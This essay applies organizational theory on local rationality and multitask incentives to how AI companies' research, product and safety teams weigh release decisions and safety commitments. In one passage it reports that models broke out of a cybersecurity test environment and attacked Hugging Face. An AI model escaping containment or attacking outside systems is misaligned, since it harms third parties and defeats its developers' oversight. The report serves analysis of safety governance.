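# How internal divisions with conflicting metrics shape AI developers' safety commitments

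## The groups inside an AI company and the promises they make

In 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the divisions among his staff "tribes" in an email to them. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the email in The Atlantic in November 2023, between the board's dismissal of Altman and his return. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later set up a profit-seeking company beneath the nonprofit to pay for computing. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that some people joined to build products, while others joined trusting that the nonprofit could stop the commercial side if necessary. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drove the two factions further apart. The first saw its 100 million users as proof of a market, while the second saw the number of users, and the abuse by some of them, as a reason to slow down. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened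 a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) describes how product, sales and marketing staff then joined the existing research and safety staff. Hao's later book, *Empire of AI*, describes three "clans" (exploratory research, safety and startup), whose quarrels she discussed on a TechCrunch podcast.

Organizational theory, the study of how people in firms and public agencies reach decisions, starts from the division of work rather than the beliefs and loyalties of tribes and clans. An AI company has separate groups, or subunits, for research, products, safety, security and policy, each with its own task, manager and measures of success. Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March, who laid much of the theory's foundation between the 1940s and the 1960s, argued that each subunit can decide sensibly on its own part of a problem (local rationality) while the company ends up with a policy that none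 of them would have chosen. The policies at issue here are safety commitments, meaning stated promises or internal rules that limit how a company trains, tests, releases or staffs AI.

### From training to monitoring

A new model goes through training, evaluation, release and monitoring, though the stages overlap and companies organize their teams differently. This section uses Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as its example and fills in the procedures from OpenAI's documents. Companies publish more about the steps than about who carries them out, so the section relies partly on the usual industry pattern to match steps to groups.

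Research staff first choose the data and the design. Computers in a data centre then adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, for weeks or months until the model predicts text well. A further round of training on examples and ratings turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Alignment researchers, who study how to make a model act as its developers intend, work mostly on this later round. Security staff guard the weights throughout, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document on how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, lists encryption, employee screening, and a requirement that more than one person approve access among its protections.

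The company then tests the model. An evaluation is a standard test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find out how it can misbehave or help someone do harm. Research staff run evaluations to see whether the model has improved, while safety staff run them to see whether it has become dangerous. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and findings from METR, an outside group that tests AI models, were consistent with that rating. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that the model would cause catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions,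 from "very low" to "low", after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the most serious of these incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The release decision brings the groups together. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, an internal committee of leaders from several parts of the company, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. "Leadership" means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, according to passages collected in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

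Product staff usually decide what customers will get, at what price and when. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announces the next version, reflects these concerns by advertising output up to 30% faster and a lower price. With the model, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the tests, the known risks and the safeguards. System cards have grown long, and the contents list that Mowshowitz (2026) gives for the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* includes biological threats, cyberattack, influence campaigns and METR's own report. Policy staff deal with governments and help word the company's public promises, and lawyers check that wording against the statutes. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for updating the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

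After release, trust and safety staff write the rules for users and act on misuse and harm. Software does much of the monitoring. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can block a request before the model answers it. Human reviewers and investigators handle cases that need judgement. Product staff monitor the same users to improve the product. In an A/B test, they give two versions to randomly chosen groups and compare how the groups behave. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring and incident reports but not A/B tests, so on paper, at least, the company keeps its procedure for severe risks separate from its everyday method of improving products.

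The boundaries between these groups change often, so any description of them applies only to one company at a particular time. In May 2026, OpenAI still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the framework. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says these staff report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

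### What each group counts

Companies publish many figures about their models but seldom disclose which ones they use to set a manager's bonus or a team's headcount. In the table, "documented" therefore means only that a named company reports or tracks the measure, and "typical" means that technology firms commonly use it for that kind of group.

| Group | Usual measures | Documented or typical | What the measures leave out |
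|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Benchmark scores, meaning results on standard tests of ability | Documented at Anthropic, which publishes them at each launch | How people will use the model; behaviour that no benchmark covers |
| Product | Revenue, daily users, launch dates | Revenue documented at OpenAI, at a yearly rate above $40 billion in August 2026 according to TNW; daily users and launch dates typical | Whether the product does its users good; harm that appears after launch |
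| Safety and alignment research | Test results set against danger thresholds | Documented at OpenAI and Anthropic | Risks for which nobody has a test; abilities the tests fail to draw out |
| Trust and safety | Policy violations found; false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguards block | False positives documented at Anthropic; violation counts typical | Harm that breaks no written rule; misuse that nobody detects |
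| Security | Outside audits, number of incidents | Audits documented at OpenAI; incident counts typical | Break-ins that nobody notices; time that researchers lose to access controls |
| Policy and legal | Reports and updates delivered on time | Deadlines documented at OpenAI; their use to judge staff typical | Whether daily practice follows the published text |

All of these are proxy measures, numbers that stand in for something harder to observe. OpenAI says its evaluations before release measure "proxies" for whether a model has reached a new level of risk. It adds that a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more. A safety team can therefore report its test results accurately and still underestimate what the model can do.

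The same event can count as a success for safety and a failure for the product. When a classifier blocks a chemistry student's harmless question, the safeguards have been cautious, but the product has failed a customer. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June launch announcement, was open about this. To release the model "both safely and quickly", the company set the safeguards to catch too much rather than too little, and it reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. By September it had reduced false positives below Fable 5's level at launch, though the safeguards on Fable 5.1 still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The 5% figure counts harmful and harmless requests together. A product manager can use it to judge roughly how often customers meet the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much misuse got past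 them, which a trust and safety manager needs to know.

One group's work can also create burdens for another. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20% during development and predicted longer waits between releases. Both would directly affect researchers and product managers. The benefit is catching a misbehaving model early, which doesn't raise benchmark scores or bring in revenue.

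### Kinds of safety commitment

A release threshold makes a model's release depend on what the model can do. Thresholds are the core of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards they require. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. If the safeguards are late, the product group misses its launch date. Much depends on how the decision-makers interpret "sufficiently".

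Test requirements oblige a company to examine a model, whatever the examination finds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a firm commitment that models within its scope "undergo" a set of evaluations before deployment. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. A safety team could cite the first sentence if a product manager wanted to skip the in-house tests, but the second would be little help in a dispute over whether to wait for an outside laboratory.

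In a pledge of resources, a company promises money, staff or computing power. The best-known is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. Outsiders can in principle check a pledge that includes a number. The *Preparedness Framework* contains a looser pledge, making the leadership responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the policy without specifying an amount.

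OpenAI has promised to publish details of its risk assessments when it launches a model, to consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, and to publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. Several of these reporting duties come from law, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The *Preparedness Framework* also includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the newer document. The difference matters to anyone inside the company who wants to rely on a promise, because its leaders can rewrite only the voluntary rules.

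Rules for model behaviour set out what a model should do, refuse or hand over to something else. They apply in every conversation, while a release threshold applies once per model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable, for everyone, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, for vetted organizations, has looser ones. When a user of Fable 5 asked about certain topics, a less capable model answered instead. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let all users search source code for security flaws, but it kept a wider safety margin elsewhere because the model had become better at cyberattack.

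### How outsiders learn what happens inside

Evidence about what happens inside AI companies comes mostly from leaks, court files, company reports and former staff. Altman's email about the tribes and the Slack messages behind *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) were both leaked. Leaked documents can be genuine and still mislead, because the leaker chooses which ones to pass on. A few days after Altman's dismissal in 2023, Hao told Hendrix that it was "really unclear who is driving the narratives" in the press, and that reporters knew the order of events but not the board's reasons.

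Court files are less selective, though the lawsuit determines what they cover. Elon Musk's case against Altman made years of correspondence public. A reader compiled it in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, along with emails that OpenAI had published in its own defence. The writers are Musk, Altman and two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, so the collection is good evidence about leaders but not about the middle managers who run subunits.

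Company reports give more detail, but companies have a clear interest in how the reports portray them. Anthropic wrote its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, for investors, and false statements in such a filing can bring legal liability. One critic, Mowshowitz (2026), argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and trying to sound like a normal business. This reading suggests comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells users and regulators before treating any of these texts as a description of how its staff work.

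Former staff know the daily routine best, but many of them left after a dispute. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in a letter published as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter gives their side of the dispute and is unusually specific about their roles. One had worked on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, another had helped to lead the programme that sets out the case for a model's safety, and two had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

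In August 2026 TNW wrote that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had announced her departure after eight months in the job. In November The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, had called Dresser that August to say that her time at the company was ending. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who read only the first could easily think Dresser chose to leave.

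## What local rationality means

A subunit is locally rational if its decisions make sense given its own goals and information, even if they are bad for the company. A product manager who watches revenue and a safety researcher who watches test results can both be locally rational while making opposite recommendations, so their disagreement doesn't show that either of them is careless or dishonest.

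### From Milwaukee playgrounds to the theory of the firm

The idea goes back to a field study of public recreation in Milwaukee in 1934–35, which Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on what the programme was for, and neither seemed to be seeking more power. Yet they argued continually over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children.

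The remedy in Simon's economics textbooks was to move money from one activity to the other until the last dollar spent on each did the same amount of good. The two managers couldn't apply it because nobody had a formula connecting a dollar of maintenance or supervision to the success of a playground, and the managers' own rough ideas of that connection conflicted. The public works head pictured a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation head pictured a place where children could play together with adult help.

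Organizational theorists call this subgoal identification. When people can't tell whether an action serves an organization's broad goal, they judge it by a narrower goal that they can apply. For example, people can't use the goal of "a good recreation programme" to decide whether to buy grass seed, but they can use "well-kept grounds". Over time, people start treating the narrower goal as a stand-in for the broad one.

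In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon traced the difficulty to the limits of the mind. *Content and process* (Gaba and Joseph, 2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, quotes his remark that people cannot deal with "the entire problem as a set of simultaneous relations". Specialists therefore each take one part of the problem, and Simon left their remaining disagreements to the managers above them. He later illustrated the advantage of dividing work with a parable of two watchmakers, which *Artificial Organisations* (2026) retells. Each watch has a thousand parts. One watchmaker assembles them in a single sequence and has to start again after every interruption. The other builds small units first, so loses only the unit in progress.

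March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) argues that divided work leads to conflict only when the groups have to decide something jointly and differ in their goals or in how they see the facts.

The term "local rationality" comes from Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). As Morecroft (1981) paraphrases the idea in *System Dynamics*, a firm's problems are too complex for an individual, so the firm divides them into separable subgoals for its subunits, and each subunit contributes to the broader objectives by meeting its own. Morecroft added that this works perfectly if the subgoals don't conflict, which nobody can guarantee when subunits depend on one another. Cyert and March doubted that senior managers ever fully settle such conflicts. They saw the firm as a coalition of groups with different goals, and counted local rationality among the ways it keeps working despite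 unresolved conflict, which they called the "quasi-resolution of conflict." Later researchers largely neglected the conflict, according to a 2020 review quoted in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026).

### Two conscientious teams with the same facts

Suppose an AI company is considering a feature that answers medical questions. Tests on a million conversations show that the feature would prompt 2,000 people to see a doctor earlier and wrongly reassure 40 who needed one. Nobody disputes these numbers. The company asks one team how to help the most users and another how to keep users from serious harm. Both teams get the same information and as much time as they want. Their members are equally able, earn the same salary whatever the company decides, and tell each other everything they think.

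The team that was asked about help recommends launching and lists the 40 as a fault to fix later. The team that was asked about harm recommends waiting until engineers have reduced the 40, and points out that the 2,000 will still benefit in a month. Neither team has made a mistake. The file contains no rule for weighing an earlier diagnosis against a missed one, so each team uses the weighting its question implies. If the members swapped teams, they would probably swap recommendations too, which suggests that character and ability don't explain the disagreement.

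This set-up excludes the usual explanations for conflict inside a company. The broadest is bounded rationality, Simon's term for how people decide when they can't find all the options, foresee all the consequences or compare them on one scale. A shopkeeper who works alone has bounded rationality but not local rationality, which arises when an organization copes with its limits by dividing a decision and giving each part its own measurable goal. Making the teams cleverer wouldn't remove local rationality, since both medical teams can already do the calculations.

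Self-interest is easier to separate from local rationality in theory than in practice. If a product manager opposes a delay because a bonus depends on the launch date, removing the bonus should remove the objection. The medical teams still disagree even though they have no bonus at stake. But Simon conceded that when a broad goal is ambiguous, self-interest and the desire for power can also influence which subgoal a person adopts, sometimes subtly.

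Economists usually explain waste inside a firm as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an owner, hires an agent whose interests differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) criticizes the economic theory of the firm for blaming internal waste on such conflicts, or on gaps in contracts, and neglecting how a firm's internal mechanisms interact. The cause matters because closer supervision, which helps when an agent shirks, won't help when a team already does exactly what its manager asked. It may even push the team to pursue its subgoal harder.

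Local rationality differs from both lack of information and bad faith. Real teams often lack each other's facts, and warnings get lost between them, but both medical teams have read the whole file, so sharing a report would not solve their problem. Bad faith requires an intention to mislead. Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* recounts that Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied at Carnegie when Cyert and March taught there, built his theory of the firm partly on opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". Local rationality requires no guile, but a dishonest manager can pass as locally rational because an honest one may give the same reasons for the same recommendation.

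### A two-week delay, judged three ways

A hypothetical company is ready to launch a model but could wait two weeks. The launch will bring in $10 million a week. Two more weeks of training would raise the model's score on a standard benchmark from 80 to 82. In the safety group's tests, 4% of attempts to get dangerous instructions out of the model succeed, and two weeks of work on the safeguards would cut this to 1%. The company can't do both in two weeks, because further training changes the model and the safety group would have to start again.

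| Option | Revenue lost | Benchmark score | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | None | 80 | 4% |
| Wait and keep training | $20 million | 82 | Unknown until retested |
| Wait and improve the safeguards | $20 million | 80 | 1% |

The product group, which answers for revenue, wants to launch now. The research group wants to wait and train the model further, while the safety group wants to wait and leave the model as it is. Each group has correctly picked the option with the best figure in its own column. Research and safety would both vote for a delay but disagree about how to use it.

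If we set aside the two benchmark points, comparing an immediate launch with finishing the safeguards first requires facts that appear in no column. For example, people with harmful aims might make 500 serious attempts a week, and the safety group might finish its work in two weeks even with the model already on sale. Launching now would then allow 1,000 attempts at the higher success rate, of which 40 would succeed. Waiting would prevent those 40 at a cost of $20 million, or $500,000 each.

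Whether that is too much depends on what a successful attack leads to. Most might yield only what a textbook contains. If one in 1,000 led to a disaster costing $1 billion, the expected damage would be

40 × 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $40 million,

which is twice the lost revenue, so the company should wait. At one in 10,000 the expected damage falls to $4 million, and the company should launch. The two sides balance at one in 2,000.

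No group measures that probability. The safety group counts successful attacks but not their consequences, and the product group has no reason to ask. Even the longer sum omits what users would have gained in the two weeks and whether the attackers would have used a rival's model instead. Nobody can add up the three columns until somebody chooses a common unit for dollars, points and percentages.

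### What executives saw in the same business case

The example assumes that people judge a decision by their own group's column. Dearborn and Simon tested something close to this in *Selective Perception* (1958). Their subjects were 23 executives from one large manufacturing company who were attending a training course. They all read the same business-school case about a steel company and wrote down what they considered the company's most important problem. The setting encouraged them to think about the company as a whole. Even so, five of the six sales executives (83%) named sales, compared with five of the other 17 (29%). Four of the five production executives (80%) named the company's internal organization, compared with four of the other 18 (22%).

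The gaps are wide, but the samples are tiny. If one sales executive had answered differently, the 83% would have dropped to 67%. The answers also didn't follow department names neatly. Three of the four accounting executives named sales too, which Dearborn and Simon attributed to their work on product profitability. Simon later said that the study had demonstrated a cognitive basis for subgoal identification, meaning that identification affects what people notice as well as what they want. That seems too strong, because sales executives know more about sales and may have named the problem they could describe best. The executives were also writing down a problem in a classroom, not making a decision.

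Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, tested the idea again with richer measures. Walsh recorded managers' entire work histories and the structure of their beliefs, and scored in three ways how they handled information about an ill-defined problem. Walsh found that the managers were not "simple-minded information processors". Outside the classroom, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that the business areas top executives had worked in did not affect which changes they noticed in their firms' surroundings.

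In *The selective perception of managers revisited* (1997), Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues then replicated both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's. Their results suggested that the earlier researchers had reached different conclusions because they had used different procedures. Managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. Experience was still somewhat related to perception, but it was associated more with overlooking certain problems than with spotting them, a pattern that Beyer and colleagues called "selective imperception".

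These results don't support the popular claim that a career in sales makes a person see sales problems everywhere, but they leave room for a narrower one. People who must name a single problem may choose one close to their own work, but many can identify problems outside it when asked for several. So their answers depend partly on the question. A company in effect asks each subunit a narrow question whenever it reviews that subunit's figures, so the narrower claim fits local rationality fairly well. This link to local rationality is an inference, since none of the four studies tested the effect of a manager's current target.

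Gaba and Joseph describe a case closer to daily work. At the electronics company Motorola, the corporate office and the division dedicated to a new technology saw the technology as an opportunity, while an older division saw it as a threat. But the technology may really have threatened the older division's sales, so self-interest could explain that division's view about as well as local rationality.

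### From divided work to distorted policy

Applied to an AI company, the argument from division of labour to bad policy has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Deciding when and how to release a model is too large a problem for one person.
2. The company therefore divides the problem and gives each subunit a subgoal.
3. Each subunit judges proposals by its subgoal.
4. The parts depend on one another, so the best choice for each part need not be the best for the company.
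5. Nobody puts the parts back together well enough to correct the difference.
6. The company therefore adopts a worse policy than it could have had.

The problem is too large for a chief executive to work through alone, even though the table above takes only a minute to read. Somebody had to produce the 4%, and a real system card covers many kinds of risk, each with its own specialists. The executive decides from their summaries and has to judge how far to trust them.

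Dividing a problem also doesn't mean that the subgoals must conflict. Simon stressed that an organization's broad goal does not uniquely determine its subgoals. The invented company could make one team answer for both revenue and the attack rate, though this might have other drawbacks. Gaba and Joseph cite a 2020 study by Obloj and Sengul, who found that firms pursuing more goals at once were less likely to improve on any given one, though this did not hold for revenue and margins.

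The work of Beyer and colleagues is the strongest challenge to the idea that subunits judge by their subgoals alone. Safety researchers may also use the company's products, own its shares and want it to survive, and a well-chosen question can prompt them to consider these wider interests. But the argument requires only that subunits tend to favor their own subgoals. A product manager who gives attack rates some weight, but too little, can still tip a close decision.

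The parts depend on one another more in some decisions than in others. *The Uneasy Organizational Matching* explains that groups working separately can solve a problem only if it splits into separate pieces. For example, the choice of encryption for a model's weights has little to do with the model's price, but a launch date affects almost everyone.

Morecroft (1983), in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, gives an example of the entangled kind of problem from a computer model of a factory. Its managers correct any shortage of stock quickly, which works well if production can respond at once. If hiring takes four to six weeks, they keep asking for more production while the new workers are still on their way, and end up with too much stock. Stocks swing up and down and take longer to settle than they would under a more patient rule. Morecroft also mentions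 magazine publishers that went out of business with record circulation, record revenues and record losses, and argues that each of their policies was probably sensible taken alone. The simulation shows that good local rules can combine badly without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in real firms.

The premise that nobody puts the parts back together is the most doubtful one for AI companies, where a few people at the top approve releases. Simon expected the hierarchy to do this, and Gaba and Joseph give reasons why it might. Senior executives depend less on any single measure than divisional managers do, and they can move resources between groups. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group at least brings together leaders from several groups. If such people weigh everything well, local rationality explains the arguments before a release but not the decision to release.

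Calling a policy "worse" requires something to compare it with. *Composition vs. Decomposition* distinguishes two ways of modelling a divided decision. A modeller can write down the organization's ideal problem and split it up, or start from the subproblems that the units already solve and look for a way to coordinate them. With the ideal problem written down, the modeller can compare its solution with what the units do. Nobody can write it down for a model launch, because nobody knows numbers such as the chance that a successful attack ends in disaster. A critic who calls a release policy distorted may therefore only mean that they would have weighed the risks differently.

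A stricter test is whether any reasonable estimate of the risks would make the policy the best one available. Suppose the invented company compromises between its product and safety groups and delays for one week. The delay costs $10 million and prevents 20 successful attacks, which is still $500,000 each. The company should delay the full two weeks if preventing an attack is worth more than that, and not delay at all if it is worth less. The three options are equally good only if the chance of disaster is exactly one in 2,000.

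## Why separate measures pull groups apart

Two subunits' goals conflict when doing better on one means doing worse on the other. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a company can't launch a model today and also spend two more weeks on its safeguards first. But measurement can make the conflict worse, or create one between people who want the same thing, because employees tend to put their effort into what is measured.

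Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the problem in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. For example, universities hope professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research. Even professors who care about teaching then spend less time on it. As Ethiraj and Levinthal explain in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009), Kerr's main insight was that imperfect measures distort effort even when everyone's interests are aligned.

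In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that the folly may be useful, because organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and some can only do so by rewarding one and hoping for the other. An AI company that pays product managers for growth and relies on their consciences for safety could defend itself this way, but whether that defence holds depends on what happens to the unrewarded safety work when the reward for growth goes up.

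### One employee with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes this problem for an employee who divides effort between tasks. It begins with the debate over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina gave students the test answers.

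A small version of the model shows the mechanism. An employee puts effort a into growth and effort b into safety, and gains p for each unit of growth effort and q for each unit of safety effort. The gain can be pay, but it can also be pride or the respect of colleagues. Effort has a cost to the employee of

½(a² + b²) + g·a·b.

The squares mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number g says how much work on one task adds to the strain of the other. At g = 0 the tasks don't interfere, and at g = 1 they draw on a single pool of energy. The employee's net gain is therefore

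p·a + q·b − ½(a² + b²) − g·a·b.

The employee keeps adding growth effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, and does the same for safety. This gives two equations:

p = a + g·b
q = b + g·a

The first can be rewritten as a = p − g·b. Putting that into the second gives q = b + g·p − g²·b, so

b = (q − g·p) / (1 − g²).

By the same steps, a = (p − g·q) / (1 − g²). The table uses g = 0.5 and q = 0.6 throughout.

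| Reward for growth, p | Growth effort, a | Safety effort, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

Raising the reward for growth from 1.0 to 1.2 cuts safety effort from 0.13 to zero, even though the reward for safety is unchanged. Above 1.2 the formula gives a negative number, which means safety effort stays at zero. The company could have kept safety effort at 0.13 by also raising the reward for safety, q, from 0.6 to 0.7, but that is hard to do if it can't tell how much safety work the employee is doing.

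The result depends on the assumptions that rewards rise in a straight line with effort, that the employee knows the rewards and decides once how to split the work, and that no rule or colleague stops the employee from neglecting a task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model, the company also sees effort only through measures that contain random error. The error doesn't change how this employee splits the work, but it makes strong rewards expensive, because people want higher pay when some of it depends on luck.

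The most important assumption is that g is positive. If safety work made growth work easier, g would be negative, and a bigger reward for growth would also increase safety effort. At g = −0.5, raising p from 1.0 to 1.2 increases b from 1.47 to 1.60. Some AI work may be like this. For example, an engineer who builds a good system for monitoring misuse also learns how customers use the product. But for an engineer with one free week before a launch, g is probably positive.

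When a company can't measure safety effort at all, it can still protect it by paying less for growth. Say that q = 0.6 is the value the employee personally places on doing safety work, and that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1.2 to the company. If the company can measure growth exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best reward for growth at

p = 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6,

which is half of what growth is worth. The employee then puts 0.4 into each task. The total benefit to company and employee, after the cost of effort, is 0.96, compared with 0.72 if the company pays the full 1.2 and gets no safety work.

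Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result when the tasks draw on a single pool of energy and the hard-to-measure task is essential. In their example, a client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all the contractor's attention to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. A fixed sum works only because people will do some work willingly, and will divide it as the client asks if no bonus favors one task.

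They also found real pay arrangements that fit their theory. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants gave up at most 10% of sales in royalties. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to protect it. Other theories could explain the same pattern, though. For product managers at AI companies, p may consist mostly of promotions and headcount.

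### Counting users gained and harm avoided

The model assumes that one task is harder to measure. In an AI company that task is usually safety, because measuring the harm a safeguard has prevented requires the safety group to estimate how much would have happened without it, which nobody observes. A new user, by contrast, leaves a record within seconds.

An A/B test can supply the missing comparison if the harm is common, but if it is rare, the test needs an unmanageable number of users. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a company needs about 157,000 users in each group to detect that a redesign raises the share who come back the next day from 50% to 50.5%. To detect that a safeguard halves a severe harm, from one user in a million to one in two million, it needs about 47 million in each group, 300 times as many.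 The company would also have to leave 47 million people without the safeguard and wait for about 47 of them to come to harm.

A clean record does not rule out risk. If a million people use a product and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. A disaster that could happen only once has no observable rate, so the safety group must rely on models and tests.

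Harm can also happen outside the company's records. The victim of a cyberattack may not be a customer and is unlikely to know which model helped the attacker. Harm to a chatbot's users can build up over months of conversation, long after the product group has reported its launch figures.

The drawbacks of safety measures, by contrast, are easy to count. A company knows how many requests its classifiers blocked, how many weeks a launch was delayed and how much computing the monitoring used. An executive who compares the groups' figures will see exact numbers for a safeguard's drawbacks but only an estimate of its benefit.

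This asymmetry doesn't always hold. Kerr's article includes an example of the opposite. A doctor can miss an illness or treat a healthy person, and doctors have more reason to fear the first mistake, because the sick patient gets worse and may sue, while a healthy person who took an unnecessary drug seldom finds out. Trust and safety staff can likewise count spam accounts and other common abuses, and a safety group can measure how often attacks on a model succeed.

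The asymmetry is greatest for harm that is both rare and severe, and it can arise within a single safety group. If managers judge the group by the number of violations it removes, the two-task model predicts that staff will shift effort from rare violations to frequent ones, even if the rare ones matter more.

### From one person's mind to the boundary between groups

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to divide many small tasks, some easier to measure than others, between two identical employees. In their model, the best arrangement never makes both employees responsible for the same task. One gets the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter workload, and the other gets the easiest, with stronger incentives. A company could therefore have reason to set up a separate safety group even if its members had no special skills.

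In the small version of the model, splitting the work between two employees removes g. A growth employee who gains 1.2 per unit supplies 1.2 units of effort. A safety employee who gains 0.6 per unit supplies 0.6 units, however much the company pays for growth. Part of the improvement comes from hiring a second person, but the company can also now reward growth strongly without reducing effort on safety, which it couldn't do with one employee.

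Splitting the tasks between two employees doesn't remove the conflict if the tasks still depend on each other. An employee with both jobs has to choose how to divide their time. After the split, neither employee has to make that choice, but the company still has one launch date and a limited supply of chips. The product manager has no reason to leave time for testing, and the safety researcher has no reason to hurry. Two groups now argue over a decision that one person used to make, and they either bargain or take it to someone above them.

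The model leaves out this argument because the two employees never have to agree on anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom recognized the limitation and wrote that "tasks like maintaining quality and producing output cannot always be separated". Ethiraj and Levinthal objected more strongly, arguing that a single decision often affects several goals, some measurable and some not, so a manager can't sort decisions by how easy they are to measure. As evidence they cited correlations of −0.14 to −0.23 among companies' financial measures, which they thought would be zero if each decision affected only one goal. The correlations could have other causes, such as a fixed budget, but the objection clearly applies to a launch date. It also applies to how readily an AI model refuses requests, which affects both revenue and misuse.

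McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* advises firms to keep two goals together when the same activity produces both financial and social value, and to separate them when the activities differ and need different skills. By this test, red-teaming belongs in a specialist group, while the refusal setting should have one owner who answers for both effects. However, INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Managers Who Wear Many Hats Be Trusted?* warns that managers with several goals can respond to failure in self-serving ways. It recommends more formal assessment to leave them less ambiguity to exploit, though such assessment is hardest to design for rare harm.

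When a company can't measure some work well enough to reward it, it can also restrict other work that it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain office rules such as bans on personal phone calls. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2% of working hours, and it makes sense when an employer can't easily measure the work that the calls displace. They suggest that much of the rigidity of bureaucracies is a sensible response to poor measurement. They were writing about employees' private business, but a release threshold works similarly. The company restricts launches instead of trying to pay people for preventing disasters, which may help explain why so many safety commitments are conditions on release rather than targets for reducing harm.

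### How too many goals stop change

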